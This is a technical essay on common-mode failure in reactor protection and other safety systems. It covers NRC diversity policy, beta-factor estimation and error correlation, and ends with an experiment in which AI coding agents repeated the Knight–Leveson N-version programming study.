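Regulators worried about common-mode failure long before reactors had digital protection systems. According to NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), a guide for staff who review digital systems, NRC's predecessor asked manufacturers in early 1969 to examine their designs for it. In analogue equipment, common-mode failures usually came from slow processes such as corrosion. Wyman and Johnson, in *Defense Against Common-Mode Failures in Protection System Design*, note that hardware failures with a common cause are often spread out in time. Operators may then find and repair the first before the second occurs. But identical programs that receive the same input can fail at almost the same moment, as the two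 units on Ariane 5 did.

NRC's commissioners settled a policy for digital systems on 21 July 1993, in a memorandum responding to a staff paper called SECY-93-087. It has four points:

1. The applicant must assess the plant's diversity and its defence in depth, meaning the successive barriers that must all fail before anyone is harmed.
2. The applicant must combine each postulated common-mode failure with each event in the plant's accident analysis, and show that the design is diverse enough to cope.
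3. If a common-mode failure could disable a safety function, something diverse must perform that function or a different one that serves instead. The applicant must document why the same failure is unlikely to affect it.
4. The control room must have displays and manual controls that are independent of the safety computers and diverse from them.

The diverse means in point 3 can be ordinary plant equipment of sufficient quality, rather than equipment built to the strictest safety standard. It can be another digital system, or an operator with enough time and information to act. The calculations in point 2 can use realistic assumptions about the plant instead of the pessimistic ones usual in accident analysis. NRC allows this leniency because it classes common software failures as "beyond design-basis" events, which are too unlikely for the ordinary design rules to cover fully.

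Under the four points, the applicant assumes that the software has failed and shows that the plant survives, rather than estimating the probability of a software failure. The applicant therefore does not have to assume that failures are independent.

### Six kinds of diversity

*Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems* (Preckshot) turned the policy into a procedure. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory prepared the report for the NRC in 1994, adapting a method that NRC staff had first used on a Westinghouse design in 1979.

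The analyst first divides the system into blocks. A block is the smallest part whose internal failures, including software errors, can credibly be assumed not to spread to other equipment. A typical block is a whole computer. Two programs on one computer usually belong to the same block, even if the operating system is supposed to keep them apart, because that separation depends on the operating system working.

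The analyst then decides which blocks count as identical. Protection systems usually have several redundant divisions, often four, and the same computer may appear in each. Preckshot's test is whether the chance of one failure affecting both blocks is "acceptably low". To help analysts judge this, he describes six kinds of diversity and ranks the ways of achieving each from most to least effective:

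| Kind | What differs | An effective example | The least effective form listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | The approach to the problem | An analogue system and a digital one | The same technology with its components arranged differently |
| Equipment | The hardware | Fundamentally different designs from different manufacturers | Different versions of one design |
| Functional | The physical action | Inserting control rods and injecting boron, which also stops the reaction | Systems that respond on different time scales |
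| Human | The people and organisations | Separate companies designing the two systems | Different testers, installers or certifiers |
| Signal | The quantity measured | Pressure and neutron flux | A second set of the same kind of sensor |
| Software | The program | Different algorithms, logic and program structure | A different programming language |

The rankings are engineering judgements. Preckshot puts programming language last because modern languages have similar features, which agrees with Bishop's findings. Preckshot cites Knight and Leveson as evidence that programmers working from the same requirements too often make similar mistakes, but calls the data "very sparse".

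The six kinds overlap. Preckshot considers different processor architectures very powerful because they force engineers to use different compilers as well. But he warns that two types of computer may run the same program, as the Boeing 777's three types of processor do.

Using different suppliers does not guarantee different equipment, because two companies may use the same chips or even sell relabelled circuit boards from a single factory. A supplier with no nuclear experience would add human diversity, but it might make basic errors that an experienced one would avoid.

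Preckshot gives rough rules for combining the six types of diversity. An analogue system easily counts as diverse from a digital one. Two digital systems with different computers from different manufacturers count as diverse if they also have some software diversity, or some functional and signal diversity. If the same developer built both on similar equipment, they would probably need different software plus either different functions or different signals to count as diverse.

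The procedure assumes that identical blocks fail together and that blocks diverse from them keep working, with no category in between. The first assumption is cautious, but given Eckhardt and Lee's result, the second is not. The analysis therefore depends heavily on the judgement that two blocks are different enough.

### One accident, step by step

A hypothetical pressurised water reactor loses its main feedwater supply. The water level in the steam generators falls, the reactor's coolant heats up and its pressure rises. The protection system has four divisions, each with a level sensor, a pressure sensor and an identical computer that should send a trip signal if either reading passes its limit.

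The analyst assumes that all four computers fail at once, without identifying the programming error. Preckshot considers it hopeless to list every possible software error, and his method does not require it. The analyst also assumes that the computers produce the most harmful credible outputs. Here the outputs indicate normal conditions, so the downstream breakers, which work perfectly, never receive a trip request. The two kinds of sensor do not help, because both signals pass through the failed computers.

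The analyst then looks for something outside the failed blocks. The equipment required by the ATWS rule could start auxiliary feedwater and shut off the turbine. The analyst can count on it if its logic is analogue, but if it uses the same computers as the trip system, it fails with them, and the analyst has found a vulnerability. The operators might also trip the reactor if they have time and their displays do not depend on the failed computers.

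Finally, the analyst calculates how the plant would respond. For an expected disturbance like this one, the radiation dose must stay below a tenth of the regulatory limit and the reactor's coolant system must remain intact. For a serious accident, the dose may reach the full limit, but the containment building must remain intact too.

The analyst repeats this for every other set of identical blocks. If the four level sensors fail instead and report plenty of water, the computers are working and trip the reactor on the pressure reading. Signal diversity is enough here, though it was useless against the computer failure.

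Eight sets of blocks and thirty events would give 240 cases. Examining them all would take a lot of work but is feasible, whereas listing every possible software error is not.

### Trying to score diversity

Preckshot's method can show that a system needs more diversity, but the designer must still decide how much and what kind. Wood, Belles and colleagues (2010) tried to fill this gap with a set of acceptable strategies in the NRC report *Diversity Strategies for Nuclear Power Plant Instrumentation and Control Systems* (NUREG/CR-7007). The report applies only after an assessment like Preckshot's has found a need for diversity. The team collected experience from nuclear and other industries, consulted experts, identified best practices and considered which differences would counter which common causes of failure.

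The report also includes a method for scoring a system's diversity. The NRC tells its reviewers that nobody has benchmarked this method and that it should not be the only basis for accepting a design.

This caution seems justified. Established practice shows which combinations engineers have trusted, but common-mode failures of well-made protection systems are too rare to show much about which combinations work. A score based on design differences also does not measure whether two systems tend to fail on the same inputs. Two systems could score well because they differ in language, manufacturer and processor, yet both mishandle the same rare sequence of events.

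### When a risk argument can replace a diverse system

The 1993 policy required an applicant to provide a diverse means whenever a common-cause software failure could disable a safety function, even one that was rarely needed. *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (SECY-22-0076; Dorman, 2022) asked the commissioners to relax this requirement by letting applicants use risk analysis to justify other measures, even if the plant then had no diverse automatic system for an important safety function.

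The proposal restricts how applicants may use probabilities. Dorman wrote that there was too little experience to trust any estimate of how often digital systems suffer common-cause failures. Existing risk models also lack the detail to compare design techniques. The NRC staff would therefore not approve a quantitative argument that good design had made such a failure less likely in a highly safety-significant system. They would accept a "bounding" assessment, which assigns the failure a deliberately pessimistic probability and calculates how much the risk to the plant could increase.

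As an example with invented figures, suppose the pessimistic probability of software failure during a certain event is 0.01, and that such a failure always damages the core. If the event happens once in 100,000 years, the failure adds at most one damaged core in ten million years, and a diverse system would make little difference. If the event happens once in ten years, the failure could add one damaged core in a thousand years. The applicant could not resolve this by claiming that careful programming had reduced the probability from 0.01 to 0.00001. Such risk arguments work best when the event is rare or when other equipment would prevent the damage.

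The commissioners approved the change, with edits, on 25 May 2023, and *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures in Digital Instrumentation and Control* (Veil, 2023) sets out the result. An applicant must now show that a postulated failure can be reasonably prevented or mitigated, or that it is not risk significant. Any measure other than diversity needs a technical justification proportionate to the risk. If the failure is risk significant and the applicant cannot show that the other measures are adequate, the plant must have a diverse means, as before.

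The commissioners allowed more flexibility on manual controls than their staff had proposed. The Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the industry, wanted to allow risk arguments for point 4 as well. Dorman rejected this because operators without independent displays and controls could not perform critical functions after a common failure of the digital system. The final policy keeps the requirement but lets an applicant propose a different approach if the plant is comparably safe.

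The NRC revised its review guide in May 2024 to match. The guide calls for the most rigorous analysis where a failure would matter most. A reactor trip system needs a detailed assessment, while a chiller for the control room's air conditioning needs a less rigorous one because operators can control the temperature in other ways or shut down the plant. For less important systems, the applicant can argue from design features, development quality and operating experience that a common failure is sufficiently unlikely.

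Applicants can also use testing to rule out a common failure, but the tests must cover every possible combination of inputs, every sequence of those combinations and every path through the logic. A device with 16 on-off inputs has 65,536 combinations. There are about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ sequences of just three combinations, and testing them all at a million per second would take almost nine years. This option is therefore realistic only for very simple devices, or for those that retain almost nothing about earlier inputs.

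American nuclear regulation has continued to move towards risk analysis. An executive order of May 2025 requires what NRC calls a wholesale revision of its regulations and guidance. In March 2026, NRC unveiled Part 53, a new licensing framework that applies to any type of reactor and allows designers to use risk analyses to determine safety requirements (Nuclear Engineering International, 2026). Further proposed rules would create more alternatives to prescriptive requirements (Power Magazine). NRC also proposed adopting a newer edition of the engineering standard for safety systems (Federal Register, 2025). The commissioners wanted the 2023 policy to apply whichever licensing route an applicant chooses, so in principle it also covers Part 53 reactors, unless the wider revision changes it.

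### Britain's non-computer backups

British regulators have addressed the same problem mostly by scrutinising reliability claims, and the designs they reviewed ended up with protection that does not run on a computer. An early example was Sizewell B, a pressurised water reactor on the Suffolk coast. In 1989, a member of Parliament asked whether it was wise to rely solely on computers for its safety. The minister replied that a computer-based primary system would protect against all faults and that there would also be a non-computerised secondary system (Hansard, 1989). A later answer, in Hansard's *Sizewell B*, adds that the secondary system used established British technology and that the nuclear inspectorate would not allow fuel into the reactor until it had assessed the safety case.

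Daly and Orme (1992), in *The reliability of the Sizewell `B´ reactor protection system*, report that common-mode failure, rather than random failure, limited the reliability that engineers could claim for each of the primary and secondary protection systems. Engineers could therefore improve the overall claim by adding a secondary system based on different technology, but not by adding identical channels to the primary system. Multiplying the two systems' failure probabilities would still assume that they fail independently.

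The EPR, a French reactor design, had two computer-based control and protection systems when British regulators began assessing it. Modern Power Systems' *The virtues of simplicity* reports that in 2009 the regulators judged this arrangement "appears overly complex". They were concerned about the many connections between the two systems and the lack of separation between safety and control functions. A letter published by ONR, the Office for Nuclear Regulation, contains a further objection, that the designers had claimed a level of reliability for lower-class systems more appropriate for the highest class.

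EDF and AREVA, the companies proposing the reactor, offered several changes, according to an assessment by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). They would add a backup that did not use computers and equip the control room with displays and manual controls of the highest safety class. The main protection system would send data to less important systems but not receive any from them. The companies would also claim lower reliability for the computers.

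The regulators accepted this as a basis for continuing but wanted to see the design, which ONR then formally requested in *Design Information for Non-Computerised Safety System Required*. EDF's *Sub-chapter 7.7* names UNICORN as the backup's hardware platform, separate from the two platforms used for the computers.

The review also led to changes in what the reactor measured. EDF and AREVA added a trip signal for high pressure in the hot leg, the pipe that carries heated water out of the reactor. ONR's assessor expected this and other changes to improve safety significantly. A non-computer backup cannot share the main system's programming errors, but it can still receive the same wrong reading.

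The practice continues in the design of the Rolls-Royce small modular reactor. Its hardwired protection system belongs to the highest safety class and its main reactor protection system to the second. ONR sees strong potential in this arrangement for keeping the two systems independent, but warns that the reliability targets for systems in the second class, one failure in 1,000, will need stronger evidence than is usual for that class.

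American policy would not necessarily have required a non-computer system in any of these plants. A US applicant may be able to rely on a different digital system or on an operator acting promptly. The British approach requires more equipment, but it reduces the need to judge whether two programs are different enough.

### Complexity and unwanted actions

A second protection system can also do harm by acting when nothing is wrong. Either system can act alone, so the two will cause more unnecessary shutdowns than one. Starting a pump or opening a valve at the wrong time can be worse than an unnecessary shutdown, because it can disturb the reactor. The second system also needs maintenance and testing, and a failure could spread through any connection between the two.

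The NRC recognises that an unwanted action may be more dangerous than no action. For example, if one division of the emergency cooling system starts by mistake and the displays falsely show that the whole system is working, the operators may take longer to understand and correct this than if nothing had started. But most unwanted actions are easy to detect because the equipment visibly operates, whereas a failure to act may stay hidden until an accident.

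The industry and its regulator have disagreed about how much analysis this problem deserves. A comment on an earlier draft of the guide, published by NRC, objected that the first three points of the 1993 policy did not explicitly cover multiple unwanted actions, and that the draft named conditions to consider without explaining how to evaluate them or what result would be acceptable. The current guide requires the assessment to cover unwanted actions but treats each one as the start of an event, so the applicant need not assume that an unrelated accident happens at the same time. In response to another comment, NRC's staff refused to limit the guide to safety-related equipment. An ordinary control system can also cause an unwanted action, especially if it is connected to a safety system.

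The EPR case suggests that complexity depends on how the systems are connected as well as on how many there are. The British regulators objected to complexity but accepted an additional system because it was simple and the other changes reduced the exchange of data. NRC's guide reduces the need for extra equipment by allowing an applicant to rely on diverse systems the plant already has. The equipment installed under the ATWS rule can serve as the backup for a new digital trip system, provided the same software failure cannot disable both.

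## The beta factor: putting a number on shared failure

Under the NRC's policy, an applicant usually assumes that a shared software failure has happened, so they don't have to estimate how likely it is. Engineers in other industries often have to show that a protection system meets a numerical target, so they need to estimate how often its redundant parts fail together. They usually use the beta factor, β, which is the fraction of a component's failures in which all its redundant partners fail at the same time.

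### Splitting the failure rate

The model comes from the nuclear industry. *A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology for the β-Factor Estimation* (Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat, 2024) traces it to a 1974 report by K. N. Fleming of General Atomics, an American nuclear company. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* (Rausand and Lundteigen) dates the first guideline on modelling such failures to 1975, as part of an American study of reactor safety.

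The beta-factor model splits a component's average hourly failure rate, λ, into two parts. Failures that affect only that component occur at rate (1 − β)λ, and failures that affect the whole redundant group occur at rate βλ. If β = 0, the components fail independently, and if β = 1, they only fail together.

Suppose a shutdown system has two channels, either of which can shut the plant down. Each channel has dangerous failures at a rate of λ = 10⁻⁶ per hour, and these stay hidden until technicians test both channels, which they do every T = 8,760 hours (one year). The probability that a channel has failed by time t after a test is about λt. This averages λT/2 over the year, so the probability that a single channel fails on demand is about 4.4 × 10⁻³.

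The pair fails if the two channels have failed separately or if a shared cause has disabled both. At time t, the probability of two separate failures is about ((1 − β)λt)², and the average of t² over the interval is T²/3. The probability of a shared failure is about βλt, which averages βλT/2. Therefore

P(pair fails on demand) ≈ ((1 − β)λT)²/3 + βλT/2.

With β = 5%, the first term is 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ and the second is 2.2 × 10⁻⁴, for a total of 2.4 × 10⁻⁴. If the channels failed independently, the total would be 2.6 × 10⁻⁵, about nine times lower. Shared failures account for about 90% of the total, although they make up only 5% of each channel's failures.

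An error of this size can change a system's safety rating. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels, of which level 4 is the most demanding. Under the bands in *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024), the pair falls in level 3, but a calculation assuming independence would put it in level 4.

Adding a third identical channel would only reduce the total from 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ to 2.2 × 10⁻⁴. Separate failures of all three channels would almost never coincide, but the shared term would not change. Using components that fail half as often would roughly halve the total.

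The 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ is slightly higher than 1.9 × 10⁻⁵, the square of one channel's average failure probability, because both channels are most likely to have failed just before a test. Eckhardt and Lee gave the same explanation for software, with the difficulty of the input in place of the time since the last test. Testing the channels six months apart would reduce the figure to 1.6 × 10⁻⁵, since one channel would always have passed a test recently. It would help more by finding shared failures sooner, provided technicians checked both channels whenever they found one broken.

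### Scoring a system to find β

The hard part is choosing β. Part 6 of IEC 61508 offers a scoring method in its Annex D, and IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (1997), a draft of that part, gives it in full. The analyst works through a checklist and adds up points for each measure that the system has against shared failures. Govardhan Rao and colleagues count 37 questions in the 2010 edition, in the same eight categories as the draft:

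| Category | One of the measures in the 1997 draft | Points for a logic system |
|---|---|---|
| Separation | Channels on separate circuit boards | 4 |
| Diversity and redundancy | One electronic channel and one built from relays | 7 |
| Complexity, design and experience | Over five years' experience with the same hardware in similar environments | 2.5 |
| Assessment and feedback | Design reviews that consider common-cause failures | 3 |
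| Procedures | Staggered maintenance, with diagnostic tests in between | 2 |
| Competence and training | Designers trained to understand common-cause failures | 5 |
| Environmental control | Operation within the tested range of temperature, humidity and so on | 4 |
| Environmental testing | Tests against all relevant environmental influences | 20 |

Using different designers who do not communicate, the central idea of N-version programming, scores 2 points, a tenth of the score for environmental testing. This weighting makes sense only because the method is about hardware, where heat, vibration and electrical interference are obvious ways to damage several channels at once.

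For a logic system, a score of 120 or more gives β = 0.5%, 70 to 120 gives 1%, 45 to 70 gives 2%, and anything lower gives 5%. The corresponding values for sensors and actuators are 1%, 2%, 5% and 10%. The analyst scores these parts separately because they may operate in different conditions. For example, the sensors may be outdoors on exposed pipes while the computers are in a controlled room.

Applied to the two channels in the example, these values give:

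| β | Probability that the pair fails on demand | Improvement over one channel | Share due to common causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 171 times | 0% |
| 0.5% | 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 93 times | 46% |
| 1% | 6.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 64 times | 64% |
| 2% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 39 times | 78% |
| 5% | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 18 times | 90% |
| 10% | 4.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 10 times | 95% |

Automatic self-tests can justify a lower beta factor, because many shared failures do not affect every channel at once. If a cooling fan stops, one channel may overheat tens of minutes before the next. A computer that tests itself every minute can find the first failure and shut the plant down while the second channel still works. The draft therefore has a separate value, β_D, for failures that the tests can detect. To find it, the analyst multiplies some of the points by up to three, depending on how often the tests run and how many faults they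 find. The lower value applies only if the system reliably reaches a safe state before the remaining channels fail.

In one of IEC's worked examples, two channels with the same technology and good self-tests score 44.5 for undetectable failures, so β is 5%. Extra credit for the self-tests raises the score to 86.5 for detectable failures, so β_D is 1%. A diverse system with the same self-tests scores 59 for undetectable failures and 126 for detectable ones, so β is 2% and β_D is 0.5%. Diversity and good diagnostics both reduce β here, but the standard has no value below 0.5%, however different the channels are.

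The method is also coarse. Another half point on the score of 44.5 would have reduced β from 5% to 2% and halved the pair's failure probability in the example above.

### What the scores rest on

IEC said in the draft that it knew of no data on hardware-related common-cause failures for calibrating the method, so the tables rest on engineering judgement. It also called the justification for tying common-cause failures directly to the random failure rate "tenuous", though it said the two correlate in practice. One suggested reason is that frequent breakdowns mean more repairs, and during each repair a technician could make the same mistake on several channels.

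Govardhan Rao and colleagues object that the standard does not explain how it assigns points to each question, so nobody can consistently add questions about new technologies. They propose 33 more questions and a different formula, which multiplies a score for the system's defences by a ceiling of 10%, 20% or 30%, depending on whether the company's safety culture is strong, moderate or poor. For a set of pressure sensors in a fictitious plant with a strong safety culture, this gives β = 5.6%. The same answers with a poor safety culture would give 16.8%. The formula is easier to extend than IEC's, but it relies just as much on judgement, and the safety culture rating alone can triple the result.

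In a later thesis, *Towards An Improved β-factor Estimation for Safety-Critical Railway Systems*, Govardhan Rao (2026) reviewed 20 beta-factor models and compared the standard's defences with historical railway safety data. She found that operational factors were the main contributors to common-cause failures, while the standard emphasises design. The Salem breakers, which stuck because of poor maintenance, fit this pattern. She also argues that the standard's estimates are often conservative, which may lead companies to add unnecessary equipment.

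### When only some of the components fail

The simple model treats every shared failure as a failure of the whole group. This is harmless for a pair, but in a group of three or more, a shared cause may disable only some of the components.

The multiple Greek letter model adds a parameter for each further component. β becomes the probability that a component's failure is shared with at least one other component, and γ is the probability that a shared failure involves at least two others. The alpha-factor model's parameters are instead fractions of failure events. In a group of m components, α_k is the fraction in which exactly k fail.

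Suppose the records of many three-component groups contain 100 failure events, of which 95 involved one component, four involved two and one involved all three. The alpha factors are 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01. These events include 95 + 8 + 3 = 106 component failures, of which 11 were shared, so β is 11/106, or about 10%. Three of those 11 came from the triple failure, so γ is 3/11, or about 27%. Common causes produced 5% of the events but about 10% of the component failures, so an analyst who confused these percentages would be wrong by about a factor of two.

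The simple model would treat all 11 shared failures as part of triple failures. If the system needs only one working component, this overstates the number of system-disabling shared failures by a factor of almost four. With two-out-of-three voting, it understates that number by about a quarter, because a shared cause can disable the system by disabling any of three pairs of components. The *PDS Method Handbook* (2010), from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, extends the beta-factor model with a correction factor for the voting arrangement.

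These models describe shared failures in more detail but need more data. If a group has never had a triple failure, analysts cannot tell from the records alone whether γ is 1% or 20%.

### Software and the beta factor

Software failures are systematic, meaning they come from mistakes in the specification, design or code rather than from parts that break. Identical programs share all these mistakes, so a β of 5% is far too low when they receive the same inputs.

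Suppose both channels of the earlier example run the same program, which mishandles one demand in 10,000. The pair's failure probability rises by the full 10⁻⁴, from 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ to about 3.4 × 10⁻⁴. Multiplying 10⁻⁴ by a hardware β of 5% would add only 5 × 10⁻⁶, a twentieth of the correct amount.

IEC limited the 1997 method to hardware for this kind of reason. The beta-factor model starts from the random failure rate, which does not depend on the program's complexity, and IEC did not consider it practicable to model systematic failures. It warned against using the result as an overall failure rate that includes software. Part 3 of the standard instead prescribes development measures meant to make shared software failures acceptably rare, much as aviation relies on a strict development process. IEC's 2010 edition kept the limit to "hardware-related" common-cause failures, and so did its 2025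 draft of a third edition, although the draft adds methods for complex semiconductors and for devices on the same circuit board.

A calculated failure probability can therefore be conservative for the hardware, as Govardhan Rao argues, but too low for the whole system because it leaves out failures of the program.

### The Idaho estimate

Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory calculated beta factors for software in *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022). They wanted to include software in the risk model of a nuclear plant instead of assuming that all of it fails. Their case study is a digital reactor trip system with four divisions. Each division has two processors that send trip signals to the next stage of the logic, and all eight processors run the same software.

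Bao and colleagues considered two kinds of shared failure, one affecting all eight processors and the other affecting only the two in a single division. They estimated a separate β for each:

| Shared failure | Hardware β | Software β |
|---|---|---|
| Both processors in one division | 0.123 | 0.568 |
| All eight processors | 0.045 | 0.429 |
| Sum | 0.168 | 0.997 |

The two software values add up to 0.997, so only 0.3% of a processor's software failures affect it alone, which seems reasonable for identical programs. The claim that more than half of the failures would stay within one division is more doubtful. The researchers justify it by the possibility that different divisions receive different inputs.

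The values come from a scheme that R. A. Humphreys published in 1987, which IEC also used as the basis for its own. Analysts grade eight defences from A (worst) to E (best). Each grade carries points, and more points mean a higher β. The original scheme gives a β of at most 0.3, which is too low for identical programs, so Bao and colleagues raised the maximum to 0.999 and gave more weight to software diversity and human interaction. They call this solution "preliminary".

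For a failure of all eight processors, the points add up to 42,918, which divided by 100,000 gives a β of 0.429. Three of the eight grades account for 98% of those points: an A for redundancy and diversity, an A+ for separation and an A for understanding. If the analysts had given redundancy and diversity a B, β would have been 0.232. Changing separation alone from A+ to A gives 0.568, the higher value for a single division.

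No software failure data went into these grades. Even the total software failure probability that the beta factors divide up, 1.87 × 10⁻⁴ per processor, is an estimate based on how likely people were to make mistakes during development. An earlier paper on the same framework, *An Integrated Risk Assessment Process of Safety-Related Digital I&C Systems* (2021), describes β as an estimate from existing data, but the case study had no such data for software.

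Bao and colleagues conclude that shared software failures do not significantly affect the trip system, because it is highly redundant and its digital components are reliable. Mechanical failure of the control rods to drop accounts for over 95% of the system's total failure probability of 1.27 × 10⁻⁶. But they put the probability that the software in all eight processors fails together at 8.0 × 10⁻⁵, about 60 times higher than that total. Their model must therefore include some other way to trip the reactor, presumably including manual action by the operators. Their conclusion thus supports a diverse backup more than it supports redundant copies of one program.

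The study is useful for comparing designs and finding which shared failures would matter most, but it does not provide a measured software β that another project could reuse.

### From β to error correlation

Software experiments usually record which inputs each program gets wrong rather than how often it fails per hour. Researchers can use such records, as in studies of AI judges, to calculate the error correlation φ, the Pearson correlation between two components' failures. It is 0 if the components fail independently and 1 if they fail on exactly the same inputs.

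Let each component fail with probability p, and let J be the probability that both fail on the same input. Then

φ = (J − p²) / (p(1 − p)).

The numerator is the excess of joint failures over what independence predicts, and the denominator is the largest value this excess can have. Solving for J gives J = p² + φp(1 − p), and dividing by p gives the probability that the second component fails if the first has failed:

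P(second fails | first fails) = p + φ(1 − p).

When p is small, this is close to φ. In the beta-factor model, the same probability is close to β, so φ is close to β for components that rarely fail. This holds for the two tested channels, which have β = 0.05. Putting p = 0.00438 and J = 0.000242 into the formula gives φ = 0.051.

However, the two quantities are not interchangeable. β is a fraction of failures, so it cannot be negative. φ can be negative, as it would be for two programs that tend to fail on different inputs. The approximation also breaks down for components that fail often, as the following values for φ = 0.1 show:

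| Each component fails with probability | Second fails if the first has failed | Joint failures compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.101 | 101 times |
| 0.01 | 0.109 | 11 times |
| 0.1 | 0.19 | 1.9 times |
| 0.3 | 0.37 | 1.2 times |

A correlation of 0.1 would count as weak in most fields, but for components that fail once in 1,000 demands it multiplies joint failures by about 100. For components that are wrong 30% of the time, the same correlation adds relatively little to the many errors that would coincide by chance. Treating the 37% in the last row as β would therefore attribute mostly chance overlap to common causes.

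If two components have different failure rates, φ can be well below 1 even when every failure of one coincides with a failure of the other. In the Knight–Leveson experiment, the forgotten 180-degree case caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another. All 37 coincided with failures of the first program, but the second failed on only 16% of the inputs that made the first fail. Counting only these failures, φ is 0.40.

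φ also depends on which inputs the researchers choose. Take the earlier example in which programs fail on 10% of hard inputs and 0.01% of easy ones. If 1% of inputs are hard, the correlation for a randomly chosen pair of programs is about 0.09. It falls to about 0.05 if half of the inputs are hard, and to zero if all of them are, because no variation in difficulty remains. The programs are the same in each case. A value of φ from a deliberately difficult test may therefore be a poor guide to how often two components will fail together in ordinary use.

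φ depends only on whether each answer is right or wrong. Some studies instead report how often two components give the same answer when both are wrong. This rate is 100% if two components are each wrong on 10% of questions, independently, and always give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, yet they give matching wrong answers on only 1% of all questions.

Now suppose a second pair are also each wrong on 10% of questions, but always on the same ones, and each picks at random among three wrong options. They agree on only a third of their shared errors but give matching wrong answers on 3.3% of questions. A check that looks for disagreement would miss more than three times as many errors with the second pair as with the first, despite the second pair's much lower agreement rate.

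## Repeating the experiment with AI coding agents

AI coding agents can write dozens of versions of a program very cheaply, so researchers no longer need to recruit students to measure how often separately written versions fail together. An agent combines a language model with a harness, a tool that lets the model write files, run programs and correct its own mistakes. In June 2026, Ron and colleagues gave agents the specification that Knight and Leveson had given to 27 students, and tested the resulting programs in nearly the same way.

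### Sixty-nine attempts at the launch interceptor

The experiment used five harnesses (Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Gemini and OpenCode) with 23 models between them, ranging from small open models to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent wrote the program in Pascal, Python and Rust, for a total of 69 attempts. The agents received the original specification, the 15 worked examples, the comparison function and a short description of what to deliver, but no suggested algorithm.

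Forty-eight of the programs passed an acceptance test of 200 random cases. Of the other 21 attempts, 12 did not produce the required program, five produced one that crashed and four produced one that gave wrong answers. Shape of Code points out that the agents had no opportunity to fix a rejected program.

The 48 versions then ran on one million random inputs. Twenty-seven never failed, and the average version failed on 0.039% of inputs, compared with 0.07% in 1986. But two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, while about 115 would be expected if the versions failed independently. The test statistic was z = 29.2, so Ron and colleagues rejected independence as firmly as Knight and Leveson had.

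### The wrong circle

Most of the shared failures came from two of the 15 launch conditions, both of which depend on whether three radar points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The correct method is to find the smallest circle that encloses the points. Many of the agents instead calculated the circle that passes through all three.

The smallest circle that encloses three points is the same as the circle through all three, unless the points form a triangle with an obtuse angle. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) form a long, flat triangle. A circle of radius 5 encloses them, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. If the given radius is 6, the points fit, but a program that wrongly uses the circle through all three will report that they do not.

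The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several harnesses. Of the 48 versions, 21 failed at least once, which gives 210 pairs of failing versions. In 121 of these pairs, both versions failed on exactly the same inputs, so their error correlation φ was 1. The two versions came from different harnesses in 87 of the 121 pairs and used different languages in 81. None of the 11 accepted versions from Codex failed.

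Ron and colleagues trace most of the failures to weaknesses in the specification. This explanation does not fit the circle fault well, because most versions got these conditions right from the same specification. The circle fault looks more like the straight-line fault of 1986, which Knight and Leveson attributed to a poor understanding of geometry.

The specification better explains a rarer fault in two conditions about angles. A program can check whether an angle is smaller than 180 degrees minus some margin, or whether 360 degrees minus the angle is larger than 180 degrees plus the same margin. The two checks are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but rounding can make them disagree very close to the threshold, which is another case of the consistent comparison problem. Some versions by Gemini 3.1 Pro used the second check and failed for this reason.

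### What voting removed

The paper's main argument for N-version programming comes from combining the 48 versions into all 17,296 possible groups of three. On average, a single version failed on 387 inputs and a majority vote of three failed on 131. In 11,844 groups, the majority vote never failed. Ron and colleagues call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

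The averages conceal which failures the voting removed. The paper does not list every version's failures, but its summary statistics fit the following breakdown:

| Number of versions | Inputs on which each version fails |
|---|---|
| 27 | None |
| 2 | The same 10 |
| 16 | The same 419 |
| 1 | About 435, none shared with another version |
| 1 | 969, including the 419 |
| 1 | 10,469, including the 419 |

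This reconstruction relies on arithmetic rather than a count from the raw records. It reproduces the 121 pairs with identical failures, the 115 coincident failures that independence predicts and the 11,844 groups that never fail. Some details may be slightly off, since Shape of Code reports 424 to 426 coincident failures within each language, while the paper reports 419.

In the reconstruction, 18 versions fail on the same 419 inputs, so a majority vote among three versions fails on those inputs whenever at least two of the three are among the 18. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 4,590 contain exactly two of the 18 (153 pairs times 30 choices for the third version) and 816 contain three. Together these make 5,406 groups, or 31% of the total. Each fails on 419 inputs, which gives an average of 130.96 failures across all groups. The published average is 130.99, so the shared fault accounts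 for almost all the failures that remained after voting.

| Source of failures | Average for one version | Average for a majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| The 419 shared inputs | 157 | 131 |
| Everything else | 230 | 0.03 |
| Total | 387 | 131 |

Voting therefore reduced the shared fault by only about a sixth. Most of the improvement came from outvoting the one version that failed 10,469 times. Without that version, the average would have fallen from 173 to 123. If all 48 versions had failed independently, each at its own rate, a majority of three would have failed on about 0.3 inputs in a million on average. Voting would then have reduced failures by a factor of more than 1,000. The actual factor was three, compared with 19 for the students' programs.

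The worst version also makes the dependence look weaker than it was. The 429 coincident failures are 3.7 times the number predicted, compared with about ten times in 1986. A version that fails so often will coincide with many other failures by chance, and this one accounts for about 85 of the 115 predicted coincidences. Leaving it out reduces the prediction to about 31 without changing the observed number, so the ratio rises to 14.

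Adding versions would reduce failures only slowly. On the 419 shared inputs, the difficulty θ is 18/48, or 0.375, so a majority vote of five versions would still fail on them 27% of the time. A system that can stop safely could instead run two versions and stop whenever their outputs differ. Such a pair would produce an undetected wrong answer on at most 57 inputs in a million on average, less than half the failure rate of the three-version vote.

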